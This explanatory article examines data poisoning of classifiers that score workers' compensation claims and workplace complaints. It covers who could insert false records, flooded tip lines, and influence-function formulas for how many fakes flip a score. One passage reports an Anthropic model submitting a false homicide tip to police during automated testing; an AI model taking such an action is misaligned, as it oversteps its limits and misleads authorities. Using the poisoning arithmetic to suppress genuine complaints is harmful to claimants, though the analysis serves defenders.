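# Training-data poisoning in classifiers that score workplace complaints and claims

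## What does a complaint or claim classifier do, and where do its training records come from?

A complaint or claim classifier is a statistical model that sorts incoming cases into classes such as "escalate" and "do not escalate". Employers, insurers and public agencies use these models because they receive more injury claims and complaints than their staff can examine closely. A learning algorithm derives the sorting rule from past cases with recorded outcomes, so anyone who can change those cases can change the rule. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering such cases to change the model's predictions.

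Each past case is a training record. It has features, which are what the organisation knew about the case (the injured body part, the employer, the delay before reporting, the wording of a complaint), and a label, which is the recorded outcome (accepted or denied, upheld or unfounded). During training, the algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels as closely as possible. For a new case, which has no label yet, the model turns the features into a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that the organisation reads as a probability. Whether the score falls above or below a threshold determines how the case is handled. If the threshold is 0.5, claims that score 0.48 and 0.52 for denial are handled differently.

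The usual measure of how well a model ranks cases is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose denial is the positive outcome, and two denied claims scored 0.8 and 0.3 while two accepted claims scored 0.5 and 0.1. The denied claim has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a denied and an accepted claim, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC averages over all pairs, one person's score can change a lot with little effect on it. The AUC also measures agreement with the recorded labels, even if those labels are wrong.

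Organisations periodically retrain their models with newer cases added, so claims that a model has scored can later become its training records. Suppose a letter carrier in the United States twists a knee stepping down from a truck. According to the Department of Labor's *FECA Program Claim Process*, the carrier files a claim in an online portal, and the form goes to the supervisor, then to the agency's own compensation staff, and then to the federal office that opens a case. If that office uses a classifier, it scores the claim at this point. A low-risk score might send the claim straight to payment. A high-risk score sends it to a claims examiner, who asks for medical evidence and writes a decision. That decision becomes the label, and at the next retraining the claim becomes a training record with some influence on how the model scores similar claims. Several people have handled the record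 by then, which affects who could falsify it.

### The federal workers' compensation model

The Federal Employees' Compensation Act (FECA) programme insures about three million federal and postal workers and receives roughly 115,000 new cases a year. Elder Research, a contractor, built a risk model for the programme and described its design in unusual detail in a 2017 case study, *Optimizing Federal Workers Compensation Claims Approval*. The company was reporting on its own work, and the results are forecasts.

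FECA already had an automatic process, called Short Form Closure, that pays small medical bills without human review. Fixed rules decided which claims qualified. NALC, the letter carriers' union, listed the conditions in March 2021: a traumatic injury, no challenge from the Postal Service, a claim created within six months of the injury, no death and no claim for lost wages. By the contractor's count, about 34% of incoming cases failed the rules at entry. Another 22% dropped out later, for instance because medical bills passed $1,500, and about 44% remained in Short Form Closure.

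Elder Research kept some of the rules and put predictions behind them. From more than 590,000 past cases it built models that estimate, from the facts available when a claim comes in, the probability that an examiner would deny it, its total medical cost and the probability of a claim for lost wages. A new claim then goes through four steps:

1. The core rules settle whether the claim is eligible for the automatic lane.
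2. The model estimates the probability of denial. If that is high enough, the claim goes to an examiner.
3. Otherwise the claim gets a cap on medical spending, between $500 and $3,000. The higher the probability of denial, the lower the cap.
4. A further estimate gives the chance that the claim will break its cap or turn into a claim for lost wages. Above 50%, it goes to an examiner. Below that, the programme tentatively accepts it, and an examiner sees it only if one of those things happens after all.

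Because the denial score also sets the cap, it affects a claimant even when it is far from the threshold. The scores separated high-risk claims from low-risk ones. The contractor expected 6.6% of the 5,000 lowest-risk claims in a given year to end in denial, against 81.8% of the 5,000 highest-risk claims. The contractor's forecast for the whole scheme compares with its estimate for the existing rules as follows.

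| | Existing rules (estimate) | With the model (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that stay in the automatic lane | 52,000 | 56,600 |
| Claims that enter it and later drop out | 22,000 | 13,500 |
| Claims in the lane that an examiner would have denied | 8,800 | 11,600 |
| Medical payments on those claims | $2.4 million | $1.8 million |

As the third row shows, the model would let through more claims that an examiner would have denied, about one in five of all claims in the automatic lane, though at a lower average cost. Elder Research conceded that this might weaken the deterrent effect of review. The counts are also uncertain, because nobody reviews claims in the automatic lane to see how many an examiner would have denied. The contractor's remedy was a control sample, a small but representative set of claims that examiners review whatever the risk engine recommends.

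Judging by the Labor Department's documents, FECA most likely sorts claims by rules, and the 2017 model is most likely a well-documented design rather than a working system. The department's *SI Use Case Inventory* ("SI" stands for super intelligence; the same entries appeared earlier in its *AI Use Case Inventory*) lists no model that scores FECA claims for denial. The nearest entry is a deployed tool that extracts data from benefit-continuation forms and picks out cases for human review. Kuppa's *Department of Labor AI Strategies*, the department's 2025 plan, lists fraud detection in benefits processing among the ideas still under consideration. *What to Expect Next*, the department's guidance for claimants, still gives a flat $1,500 treatment limit for claims that the programme has closed administratively. That figure comes from the old rules, whereas the contractor's design used sliding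 caps. The inventory may be incomplete, though, and a claims system that nobody thinks of as AI could include a score.

### Triage in South Australia and New South Wales

A claim model can predict outcomes other than denial. *Analytics-assisted triage of workers compensation claims* (Kolyshkina and Lebedev) describes a 2014 project at ReturnToWorkSA, South Australia's workers' compensation insurer, to predict which claimants would stay on income support for a year or more. The model makes its prediction 13 weeks after the worker lodges the claim, when more than 80% of claimants have already gone back to work. The first attempts used three different methods and explained only 11 to 13% of the variation in outcomes. Results improved once the team added the delay in reporting, details of treatment (including whether the worker took a potent opioid) and the worker's earlier claims. The finished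 model uses 36 characteristics to place each claim in one of six segments, so that case managers can concentrate on the riskiest. Because the model uses earlier claims, a false claim in the archive can count twice, once as a training record and again as part of a worker's history when that worker next gets hurt.

The insurer icare, which covers 326,000 employers and 3.6 million employees in New South Wales, uses triage to decide how much support a claimant needs and which case worker should provide it. According to GovTech Review's *Case study* (2020), which the software vendor SAS wrote, icare's triage model uses 96 data points and 61 "biopsychosocial" variables per claim. Icare began with rules, then moved to a regression model and later to a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. SAS reports a 15% gain in accuracy from the switch to the random forest. As of March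 2020, according to SAS, the model was in live use and still learning from claims, with more than a year of claims data available for further training, and its engine answered up to ten requests a second.

A wrong score in either scheme costs the claimant attention or services. It does not by itself refuse a benefit.

### Harassment, discrimination and hotline reports

There is much less documentation for complaints than for injury claims, and most of it comes from vendors. SHRM's *Predicting Misconduct*, an article from about 2021 for human-resources managers, covers makers of reporting software. Vault Platform, a London firm, claims that its AI identifies patterns of harassment or fraud across an organisation and shows managers where reports cluster. AllVoices was testing AI on its platform at the time. A Work Shield customer reported faster investigations and credited both the software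 and dedicated outside lawyers. None of these descriptions includes an independent test, and none involves a model that scores whether an individual complaint is worth investigating.

One Vault feature, GoTogether, does control which complaints go forward. It moves a complaint to the next stage of investigation only when several people have independently filed against the same person. This counting rule is not trained on past cases, so poisoned training data could not affect it, though false complaints filed directly could.

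In the public sector, *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Ghorakavi, 2025) sets out how the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that handles discrimination charges, approves and tracks its uses of AI. The plan describes a governance board and an impact review but names no system that scores charges. The closest system in the Department of Labor inventory is a deployed one that ranks public feedback comments by how likely staff are to be able to act on them. It works much like a complaint classifier, scoring text to direct staff attention, but the text is public feedback rather than an accusation against a supervisor.

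Private employers have little reason to publish what their hotline software does, so the absence of published accounts is weak evidence that no one scores complaints. Without such accounts, the argument about complaint classifiers relies for now on an analogy with injury claims.

### Tables and text

The FECA and ReturnToWorkSA models and icare's triage engine all learned from tables with one row per claim and one column per feature. A hotline report is mostly prose, so a text classifier converts the words into numbers and learns which wordings tend to go with which label. The Labor Department already uses such a model for workplace injuries, an "autocoder" that assigns injury and illness categories from narrative reports and leaves uncertain ones to staff. Someone poisoning a text classifier can put any phrase in a false report, without having to fit it into a table's columns.

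Insurers are moving towards using text data. For *Artificial Intelligence in Workers' Compensation*, Savych and Thumula (2025) interviewed 34 people from 20 organisations in the field, most of whom now mean large language models when they talk about AI. According to the paper, adjusters could draw on claim notes and phone transcripts that older models could not use. Savych and Thumula treat all their examples as aspirational, since some interviewees described what they already did and others what they hoped to do.

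Developers train a tabular foundation model once, in advance, on other data. The user then gives it labelled past cases together with the new case, and the model predicts the new case's label from those examples without being trained on them. A false record therefore affects predictions as soon as someone adds it to the examples and stops when someone removes it, whereas an ordinary model must be retrained before either change takes effect.

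### What a label records

Many of the people Savych and Thumula interviewed saw it as an advantage that models reproduce the patterns in their training data instead of producing untested solutions. That advantage depends on how sound the labels are, and they have several faults even without an attacker.

A label records an official's decision, which may reflect missing paperwork. Under the Department of Labor's *FECA Part 2*, the programme's procedure manual, an examiner should accept a claim as soon as the evidence is sufficient and may deny it only after the claimant has had 60 days to supply more. A claim can therefore be labelled "denied" because the injury did not happen at work or because a doctor's report never arrived. The procedure also changes, so the same file could be labelled differently under different versions of the manual. The manual used to require a second look at the evidence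 about halfway through the 60 days. NALC reports that a recent revision, Transmittal 26-2, dropped that step for new claims and made a second medical opinion compulsory before the programme accepts certain long-term disease cases.

Labels also come late. By the Department of Labor's figures, a decision can take 75 days for a traumatic injury and 180 for a very complex claim. A claimant then has 180 days to ask for review by an appeals board, which may need another year. A complex claim could therefore be labeled "denied" for about eighteen months before the label changes to "accepted", and a model trained in the meantime would learn from the wrong label. The model's score may also influence the examiner's decision. Elder Research suggested giving examiners each claim's risk group (low, medium or high). An examiner who knows that a claim is "high risk" may be readier to deny it, in which case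 the new label partly repeats the old score.

The largest gap is in the automatic lane. NALC notes that the programme records a Short Form Closure as "closed/all benefits paid", although no examiner has ruled on the claim. Dixon, writing for the same union in 2010, called closure a purely administrative procedure, and none of the closure codes he cited refers to a denial. Anyone training a two-class model must either label these cases or leave them out. If they are labelled "accepted", the contractor's own forecast implies that about 11,600 claims a year, roughly a tenth of all new cases, would enter the training data with a label that an examiner would have reversed. If they are left out, the model learns only from claims that looked doubtful enough to examine and has to extrapolate to the rest. Elder Research does not explain which it did with the 590,000 past cases.

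A false claim small enough to stay in the lane would also enter the archive with an "accepted" label that no examiner gave it. Only the control sample produces labels from examiners for such claims, and it is small by design.

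## Who could put false records into the training data, and has it happened?

Anyone who can create or edit a case file can put a false record into the training data. That includes complainants, case handlers, database administrators and software vendors. People have flooded official complaint forms with false reports, and spammers have tried to skew Gmail's spam filter by mislabelling mail. None of these incidents is confirmed to have poisoned a complaint or claim classifier.

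### What each attacker controls

To change a model's predictions, an attacker needs to get false records into the archive with a label that serves their purpose. Some people can assign that label themselves, while others can only predict what it will be.

| Source | Features and text | Label | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside complainant or claimant | Writes the account and fills in the form | Cannot set it, but can often predict it | As many reports as the form accepts |
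| Supervisor or employer | Can add a statement or dispute the facts | Can influence it | Cases from one workplace |
| Case handler | Can edit notes and coded fields | Sets it | The handler's own caseload |
| Database administrator | Can change any field | Can change it | The whole archive |
| Vendor that pools clients' data | Can alter records or pass on false ones | The same | Every client that uses the pooled model |

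Outsiders can add false records to a hotline's data much more easily than to an injury-claim archive, because anyone can submit a report through an anonymous web form. A false injury claim needs a real employee and, in the federal scheme, has to get past the supervisor and the agency's own compensation staff. A small claim that gets past them can be processed automatically, which makes its label predictable.

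A case handler can reach fewer records than a database administrator but decides the outcome of each one. A handler might close well-founded complaints against a friend as unfounded. This is label flipping if the handler means to change the model and ordinary misconduct if the goal is only to protect the friend, but the effect on the model is the same. A database administrator could make the same change to thousands of records years after the cases closed, when nobody has a reason to reopen them.

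Vendors can spread false records without meaning to. According to Savych and Thumula, people who build models for workers' compensation worry about having too little data, especially on rare events. A vendor can get more data by training a single model on several clients' claims, but a false record filed with one client then affects scores at all the others, even if their own archives are clean. Savych and Thumula found that employers are often uneasy about sharing data in this way, though their concerns were confidentiality and money. One feared that the data would reveal the range in which it settles claims. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey of attacks on neural networks, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) name third-party data vendors as a point of entry for poisoned data.

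Zhao and colleagues sort attacks by whether the attacker alters the labels, the features or both. An outside complainant cannot alter the labels directly, but the investigator may assign the label the complainant wants.

### False reports with accurate labels

Suppose night-shift workers at a warehouse have complained, truthfully, about unpaid overtime. Someone who wants such complaints ignored sends the hotline dozens of invented ones about shifts that never took place. An investigator checks each one against the time records, finds no evidence for it, and correctly closes it as unfounded. At the next retraining, most of the records that mention unpaid overtime on the night shift are labeled "unfounded". The classifier therefore gives the next genuine complaint with similar wording a lower score, by an amount that depends on the model and the number of fakes.

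The records are false but their labels are accurate, so auditing closed cases for wrong decisions would not help, because a second investigator would reach the same verdict. The damage can also grow after the attacker stops. If staff close low-scoring reports without investigating them, genuine complaints enter the archive as "unfounded", and the next model is trained on those wrong labels too.

The closest published parallel is an attack on an email spam filter. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns from messages marked as spam or legitimate. They assumed that the attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and that the filter would always learn the attack emails as spam. That label is correct, since they "genuinely are spam". In their example, a dishonest contractor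 sends the victim spam containing the names of rival companies, their products and their employees. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and keeps the rivals' real bids out of the inbox.

Nelson and colleagues tested a poisoning attack on a spam filter trained on 5,000 messages, half of them spam. They targeted 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails and added 300 attack emails to the training data. Even when the attacker could guess only 30% of the words in the target email, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets to spam or "unsure".

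Researchers also tried a cruder attack, in which each email contained a whole dictionary so that almost any legitimate message would share words with it. About 100 such emails in a training set of 10,000 made the filter useless. But the emails were so long that when they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. The attack on a chosen email needs only words likely to appear in that email.

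These figures do not apply directly to complaints. SpamBayes scores each word separately, while many newer text classifiers take context into account, and investigators may treat a suspicious complaint differently from how a mail user treats spam. But any classifier that learns from wording has the same weakness, because it can learn to associate the wording of genuine cases with the label correctly given to fake ones.

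The attack fails if someone removes the fakes before retraining. Utah's state auditor had to screen out fake complaints on a large scale in 2024. On 1 May, the auditor opened an online form for complaints under HB 257, a law that restricts which public bathrooms and locker rooms transgender people may use. Supporters of transgender rights quickly sent thousands of false complaints, according to Axios' *Utah launched a tip line to enforce trans bathroom law* (2024). Two weeks after the launch, the Utah Office of the State Auditor had counted more than 10,000 frivolous complaints and no legitimate ones. *State Auditor Releases Sample of Frivolous HB 257-Related Complaints* (2024) reports this count and adds that staff had already deleted most of the frivolous complaints during initial screening.

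*State Auditor Provides Update for Screened HB 257-Related Complaints* (2024) reports that by 22 May the office had received more than 12,000 complaints and picked out five for closer review. If the office had kept every complaint and labelled all but those five "unfounded", a classifier could have been right at least 99.9% of the time by calling every complaint unfounded.

Deletion works best against fake complaints that would do little harm if they stayed in the data. A text classifier can usually distinguish an obscene joke from a workplace complaint, so the joke has little influence on how real complaints are scored. The Utah office kept the five complaints because each might have been a good-faith attempt at a plausible allegation. A carefully written fake could pass the same test, and fakes of that kind are the most likely to affect the scores of genuine complaints.

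An organisation can also keep fake records in its archive but leave them out of training, provided that staff code them separately, for example as "invalid submission" rather than "unfounded". If an investigator believes a fake complaint and upholds it, the label is wrong as well, and the classifier will tend to give similar complaints higher scores.

### Flooded intake channels

The largest documented set of false submissions went to the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, in 2017. The commission was taking public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York Attorney General's office investigated and concluded that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press).

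Investigators traced the fake comments to both supporters and opponents of net neutrality. Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repealing the net neutrality rules, or about 50 cents each. The campaign hired marketing firms, which copied names and addresses they had already collected and claimed that those people had agreed to take part. One firm used details stolen in a data breach. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in support of net neutrality. Investigators could not identify who was behind another 1.6 million, many with mailing addresses outside the United States. They found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud directly, but three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million in fines.

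The case shows that one person can easily send a large number of fakes. Checking whether a named sender exists would miss many of them, because they used the details of real people.

In 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, in effect the US government's human-resources department, asked federal employees to email reports of colleagues who were disguising diversity programmes, and threatened "adverse consequences" for staff who failed to report. According to HuffPost's *Internet Spams Trump's 'DEI Truth' Tip Line With Porn, 'Simpsons' Jokes*, members of the public were apparently sending it film quotes and pencil drawings. Some social media users proposed reporting white colleagues and Trump nominees as unqualified "diversity hires". Such messages would look more like real reports than film quotes would. The agency declined to comment on whether the spam had affected the line, and HuffPost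 noted that staff could simply filter for government addresses.

The U.S. Department of Education opened a similar portal, "End DEI", for reports of discrimination in schools and said it would use them to identify possible areas for investigation. According to OutSFL's *Department Of Education Launches 'End DEI' Web Page*, an Instagram account encouraged its more than two million followers to file false reports, for instance by typing out song lyrics. The Advocate's *Trump and Moms for Liberty open snitch line for DEI in schools* described a flood of film scripts and newsletters. The form accepted descriptions of up to 450 words, which is too short for Nelson and colleagues' dictionary attack but long enough for a convincing invented complaint.

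The size of the 2025 floods of reports is uncertain, and some accounts exaggerated them. PolitiFact rated as false a claim that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had paused its tip line because most callers were reporting Elon Musk. The line had a recorded message about high call volume, but PolitiFact found no evidence that reports about Musk were the cause.

The evidence is better for a portal that the New York Attorney General opened in October 2025 to collect reports on the conduct of federal immigration officers. Straight Arrow's *NY AG Letitia James gets hundreds of taunts, racial slurs* drew on submissions that the outlet obtained through a public-records request. Most of those from a one-month period were irrelevant. Pages of racial slurs, sent with fake email addresses, all arrived the day after the launch. The records also included a message from someone whose husband had received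 a removal notice, so anyone deleting the abuse would have had to keep that message.

Agencies do not always delete comments they know to be false. Straight Arrow described a 2017 *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found thousands of comments submitted to federal agencies under invented names or the names of people who were dead or had never written them. Most of the agencies the newspaper contacted either kept the comments as public records or told people who found their own names to ask about removal. If an agency that kept the fake comments trained a model on its archive, they would be in the training data unless someone had marked them.

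In all these cases, people got false submissions into an intake channel. Poisoning a classifier would also require a model to learn from the submissions and change its scores as a result, and none of the cases shows that this happened. The people behind the submissions had other aims, such as faking public support or protesting against the channel itself.

### The attacks on Gmail's filter

Google has reported attempts to corrupt a model in daily use. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is label flipping, because the reports change the label on the spam without changing its text. The aim is to get similar messages through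 the filter.

Bursztein did not report whether any of the attempts changed the filter's decisions. The account comes from the company that runs the filter, which could observe the attacks, but no independent party confirmed them. Even so, this incident is the closest of these to an attack on a complaint classifier, because the attackers deliberately targeted the training data.

Unlike Gmail's users, though, complainants normally do not supply labels. The closest equivalent in a complaint system is a case handler who records false outcomes. An employer could accidentally give the same power to people who don't handle cases, for instance by letting the managers named in complaints mark alerts as "not useful" and then training the model on those marks.

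Bursztein also described attacks that use feedback against legitimate content, such as the thousands of one-star ratings that users of the message board 4chan left for CNN's app in 2017. He warned against assuming that whoever benefits from false feedback is responsible for it, because attackers had boosted innocent users' content to get those users punished. Similarly, if a run of fake complaints discredits other complaints about a supervisor, the fakes may have come from the supervisor, a prankster, or someone who wants the supervisor blamed.

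An employer or insurer might not discover that its classifier had been poisoned. Fake complaints with accurate labels would appear in both the training and test data, and the model would score them correctly. The AUC could even rise while genuine complaints on the same subject got worse scores. An organisation that did notice the poisoning would have little reason to disclose it.

### Grievances written by AI

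In 2025 and 2026 there were reports of employees using chatbots to write workplace grievances. These grievances can be genuine, and a chatbot may help someone who struggles to write a formal letter. But people who use the same few chatbots for the same task are likely to produce letters with similar structures and phrases. Documents from the other side of a case may be changing in the same way. Savych and Thumula cite surveys in which 32% of claims adjusters and 30% of attorneys said they used AI in their work.

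When many employees write their complaints with the same chatbot, the similar wording could give each false record more influence on a text classifier. A fake complaint from that chatbot may share distinctive phrases with hundreds of genuine ones, instead of the few it would match if employees used their own words. Similar wording also becomes a less reliable sign that one person wrote a batch of complaints, so staff who treat it as proof could throw out genuine ones.

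Chatbot phrasing could come to predict a weak complaint even without an attacker. If chatbots make grievances easier to file and more weak ones arrive as a result, investigators could correctly close these as unfounded, and the classifier would learn to score chatbot phrasing lower. An employee with a strong case who used a chatbot for help with English would then get a lower score because of other people's complaints. This is an inference from how text classifiers learn, not a measured effect.

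AI systems can also file false reports. In October 2026 an Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip through a Philadelphia police website, according to Reuters' *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026). The police said that Anthropic had notified the authorities and attributed the tip to an automated testing process. By that account, nobody was trying to change a model's predictions, so this was not data poisoning. But if the tip entered a classifier's training data, it would have the same effect as one invented by a person.

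## How does an added record change the score of someone else's complaint?

An added record moves the scores of similar cases towards its own label. The size of the shift depends mostly on how many genuine records describe similar cases, and hardly at all on the size of the archive. A few false records can therefore reverse the outcome for an uncommon kind of complaint.

Suppose an employer's archive holds 10,000 complaints, and 40 of them share the same site, shift and type of complaint. Investigators upheld 30 of the 40. A simple classifier scores a new complaint by the share of matching records labeled "upheld", so a complaint that fits this pattern scores 30/40, or 0.75. The employer escalates any complaint that scores at least 0.5. Someone then files 21 invented reports that fit the pattern, equal to 0.21% of the archive, and investigators correctly close them as unfounded. After retraining,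 the pattern scores 30/61, or 0.49, so the employer does not escalate the next genuine complaint that fits it.

To generalise, let n be the number of matching records, u the number of those with the label "upheld", and t the threshold. Adding k unfounded fakes changes the score from u/n to u/(n + k), which is below the threshold when

k > u/t − n

In the example, 30/0.5 − 40 is 20, so 20 fakes would leave the score exactly at the threshold and the 21st would take it below. The rule does not depend on the size of the archive, so the same 21 fakes would be enough in an archive of a million records if the pattern still had 40. The attacker would need 201 fakes if the pattern grew to 400 records with 300 upheld. In general, the share of fakes among the matching records must exceed 1 − t/p, where p is the original score, which is one third in this example.

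The margin between the score and the threshold matters as much as the number of records. If investigators had upheld only 21 of the 40 complaints, three fake records would be enough. With the original 30 upheld, three would also be enough at a threshold of 0.7, but a threshold of 0.3 would require 61.

Fake complaints that investigators uphold raise the score by the same arithmetic. If a pattern has 10 upheld complaints out of 40, adding 20 upheld fakes would bring it to 30 out of 60, which meets a threshold of 0.5.

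### Leverage

Few classifiers keep a separate count for every pattern. A linear model gives each feature a coefficient and adds up the coefficients that apply to a case, so a record that matches a complaint only in part still affects its score. The least-squares method picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of the squared differences between predictions and labels, with "upheld" as 1 and "unfounded" as 0. For this method there is an exact formula. If the model predicts p for some case, and someone adds k copies of that case with label y, the new prediction is

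(p + khy) / (1 + kh)

where h is the leverage of the case. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, define the leverage of a record as the weight of its own label in its own prediction. If a record has a leverage of 0.1, changing its label from 0 to 1 raises the model's prediction for it by 0.1. Leverage depends on the features of all the records but on none of the labels. In the formula, h comes from the archive as it stood before the copies arrived.

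The archive is a matrix X with one row per record, and A = XᵀX. A case with features x has leverage h = xᵀA⁻¹x. Adding k copies of that case with label y changes A to A + kxxᵀ and adds kyx to the product of Xᵀ and the labels. The Sherman–Morrison identity, a standard rule for inverting a matrix after such a change, shows that the new inverse times x is A⁻¹x/(1 + kh). Multiplying out then gives the formula.

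The result is a weighted average in which the old prediction has weight 1 and the new label has weight kh. In effect, this averages the k fakes with 1/h genuine records. If the pattern in the example has its own coefficient and no other applies to it, the model predicts the average label of the n matching records. Each label then has weight 1/n, so h = 1/n. Setting y = 0 and p = u/n turns the formula into u/(n + k), and 21 fakes give 0.75/(1 + 21/40), or 0.49, as before.

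An added record changes a score less when the model shares coefficients between patterns. Hoaglin and Welsch show that the leverages of all records add up to the number of coefficients, so the average leverage is the number of coefficients divided by the number of records. Suppose the 10,000 complaints come from 25 combinations of site and shift and cover 10 types of complaint, with 40 records for each pairing. A model with a coefficient for each of the 250 pairings gives every record a leverage of 1/40. A model with one set of coefficients for site and shift and another for type has only 34 independent coefficients and gives every record a leverage of 0.0034. If this model also scored the target pattern at 0.75, an attacker would need 148 fakes to bring the score below 0.5.

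Those 148 fakes would also change the scores of other complaints, because the patterns share coefficients:

| Complaint | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Same site and shift, same type | −0.25 |
| Same site and shift, another type | −0.18 |
| Another site or shift, same type | −0.07 |
| Another site or shift, another type | +0.01 |

An attacker needs few added records to poison a model that has a separate coefficient for each narrow pattern, and the damage stays within that pattern. When patterns share coefficients, the attacker needs more records, but the damage spreads to people whose complaints the attacker may never have thought about. Model types differ in how much they share coefficients, so the number of records needed to poison one type does not carry over to another.

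A record's influence depends on both its leverage and how far its label is from the model's prediction. Hoaglin and Welsch illustrate this with ten wooden beams, whose strength they predict from density and moisture. Beam 4 has the highest leverage, 0.60 against an average of 0.30, because its combination of density and moisture is unusual, though neither value is extreme. But removing beam 1, which has a leverage of 0.42, changes the prediction for beam 1 more than removing beam 4 changes the prediction for beam 4, because beam 1's strength was much further from what the model predicted. Similarly, a complaint with a rare combination of features has little effect if its label agrees with what the model already predicts.

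### Influence functions for logistic regression

Least squares can predict values below 0 or above 1, so developers often use logistic regression for classification. It adds up coefficients in the same way, but the total is the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the probability of "upheld" divided by the probability of "unfounded". A score of 0.75 means odds of three to one and log-odds of 1.10, and a score of 0.5 means log-odds of 0.

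In general, no exact formula gives the effect of an added record on a logistic regression, because the training algorithm finds the coefficients by repeated adjustment. An influence function estimates the effect without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted this tool from robust statistics to modern machine learning. They mostly apply it to the model's loss, a measure of its error on the target case. For the target's log-odds, the same reasoning gives

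change in log-odds ≈ xₜᵀ H⁻¹ x (y − p)

Here y − p is the error on the added record, its label minus the current model's score for it. If the model scores a fake report at 0.75 and an investigator closes it as unfounded (label 0), the error is −0.75. If the model scores the fake at 0.02, the error is only −0.02, so the record has far less effect. This is one reason an absurd report does less harm than a plausible one.

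The vectors xₜ and x hold the features of the target complaint and of the added record. If each feature is either present or absent, multiplying the two vectors would count the features they share. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, adjusts that count for the rest of the training data. The Hessian H measures how sharply the total loss on the training data rises when the coefficients move from their best values. Where many records constrain a coefficient, H is large, its inverse is small, and a new record changes that coefficient little. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training records. Each record adds to the resistance in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its score, so records scored near 0.5 add the most and those scored near 0 or 1 add the least.

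The Hessian correction can also reverse the direction of an effect. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and asked which training images helped it to recognise one particular 7. All the other 7s appeared to help when they left out the Hessian, but many were found to increase the error once it was included. An upheld complaint can therefore lower the score of another genuine complaint, even if the two share features.

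For the 40-record pattern with its own coefficient, H is 40 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 7.5. Adding one fake record labelled unfounded should therefore lower the log-odds by 0.75/7.5, or 0.10. Refitting the model lowers them by 0.095, so the estimate is close for a single record.

Koh and Liang produced a similar reversal with real records. They used logistic regression to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, with about 20,000 training records and 127 features. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of them had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 children who had not returned, which raised the share of these children who had returned from one in eight to three in four. The new model misclassified many of the children in the test set.

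The deleted records made up about 0.1% of the data. The coefficients gave little sign of the problem, because 14 other features had larger ones than the feature that marked a patient as a child. The influence function did reveal it, since for one misclassified child, the four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential records. Koh and Liang deleted records rather than added them, to simulate a mismatch between hospitals, but the cause was the same as in the complaint example, in that very few records determined the prediction for a small group.

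### Where the approximation breaks down

The influence function measures the slope at the current fit and extends it in a straight line. For the 40-record pattern, the starting log-odds are 1.10 and the estimated effect of each fake is to subtract 0.10, so 11 fakes should be enough to cross the threshold. It actually takes 21, because each fake lowers the pattern's score, which leaves a smaller error for the next fake to correct, and also adds resistance to further change. A Newton step includes the added records' resistance but still measures everything at the starting score, and it gives an estimate of 16.

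Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested the approximation on groups of records. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data, then removed each group in turn and retrained the model. The influence function usually underestimated the effect of the removal, often by a lot, but it ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects. Koh and colleagues note that the function tends to overestimate the effect of adding a group.

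A defender who uses an influence function on a clean archive to estimate how many fakes would reverse a decision will tend to get too low a number, as with the 11 above. One who uses it on a poisoned archive to estimate the score without the fakes will tend to underestimate the recovery. In the example, it predicts that removing all 21 fakes would bring the score back to 0.66, when the true figure is 0.75. The rankings were good on real data, but Koh and colleagues also constructed artificial data on which the influence function and the Newton step had opposite signs. An organisation that finds a suspicious group this way should therefore retrain without it before drawing conclusions.

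The estimate can be inaccurate even for a single record when a model has about as many features as training records, as text classifiers often do. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) correct the estimate for removing a record by dividing it by 1 − h, where h is a version of leverage for logistic regression. In the 40-record pattern, h is again 1/40, and the correction is less than 3%. When h is 0.8, the corrected effect is five times the original estimate. One of their datasets has 4,137 emails and 3,294 word features, so a single message can supply much of the evidence about a rare word.

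Rubinstein and Hopkins also tried the correction on a simple kind of poisoning. They added a test image of a vehicle to the training data with the wrong label, such as a car marked as a truck, and estimated how removing it would change the model's prediction for the same image. The ordinary influence function underestimated the change, while the corrected one came much closer. A false complaint that closely copies the wording of a genuine one is a similar case, and an ordinary influence check could miss most of its effect.

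The formula also assumes that the training loss is smooth and has a single lowest point, and that training has reached it. Neural networks rarely meet these conditions. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that the Hessian may have negative eigenvalues away from the optimum, and *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) notes that the usual result requires a strictly convex loss. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for a network that had not fully converged, after adding a term to stabilise the Hessian. That network had only 2,616 parameters, so the result is weak evidence about large language models.

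Tree-based models such as icare's random forest are a poor fit for another reason. A decision tree sorts cases into groups through a series of yes-or-no splits and scores each case by the training records in its group. An added record may change one group's average slightly, or it may move a split and send the target complaint to a different group. If the complaint changes groups, its score can jump, and a slope measured beforehand would not predict the jump.

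### Flipped labels, injected records, near-duplicates and triggers

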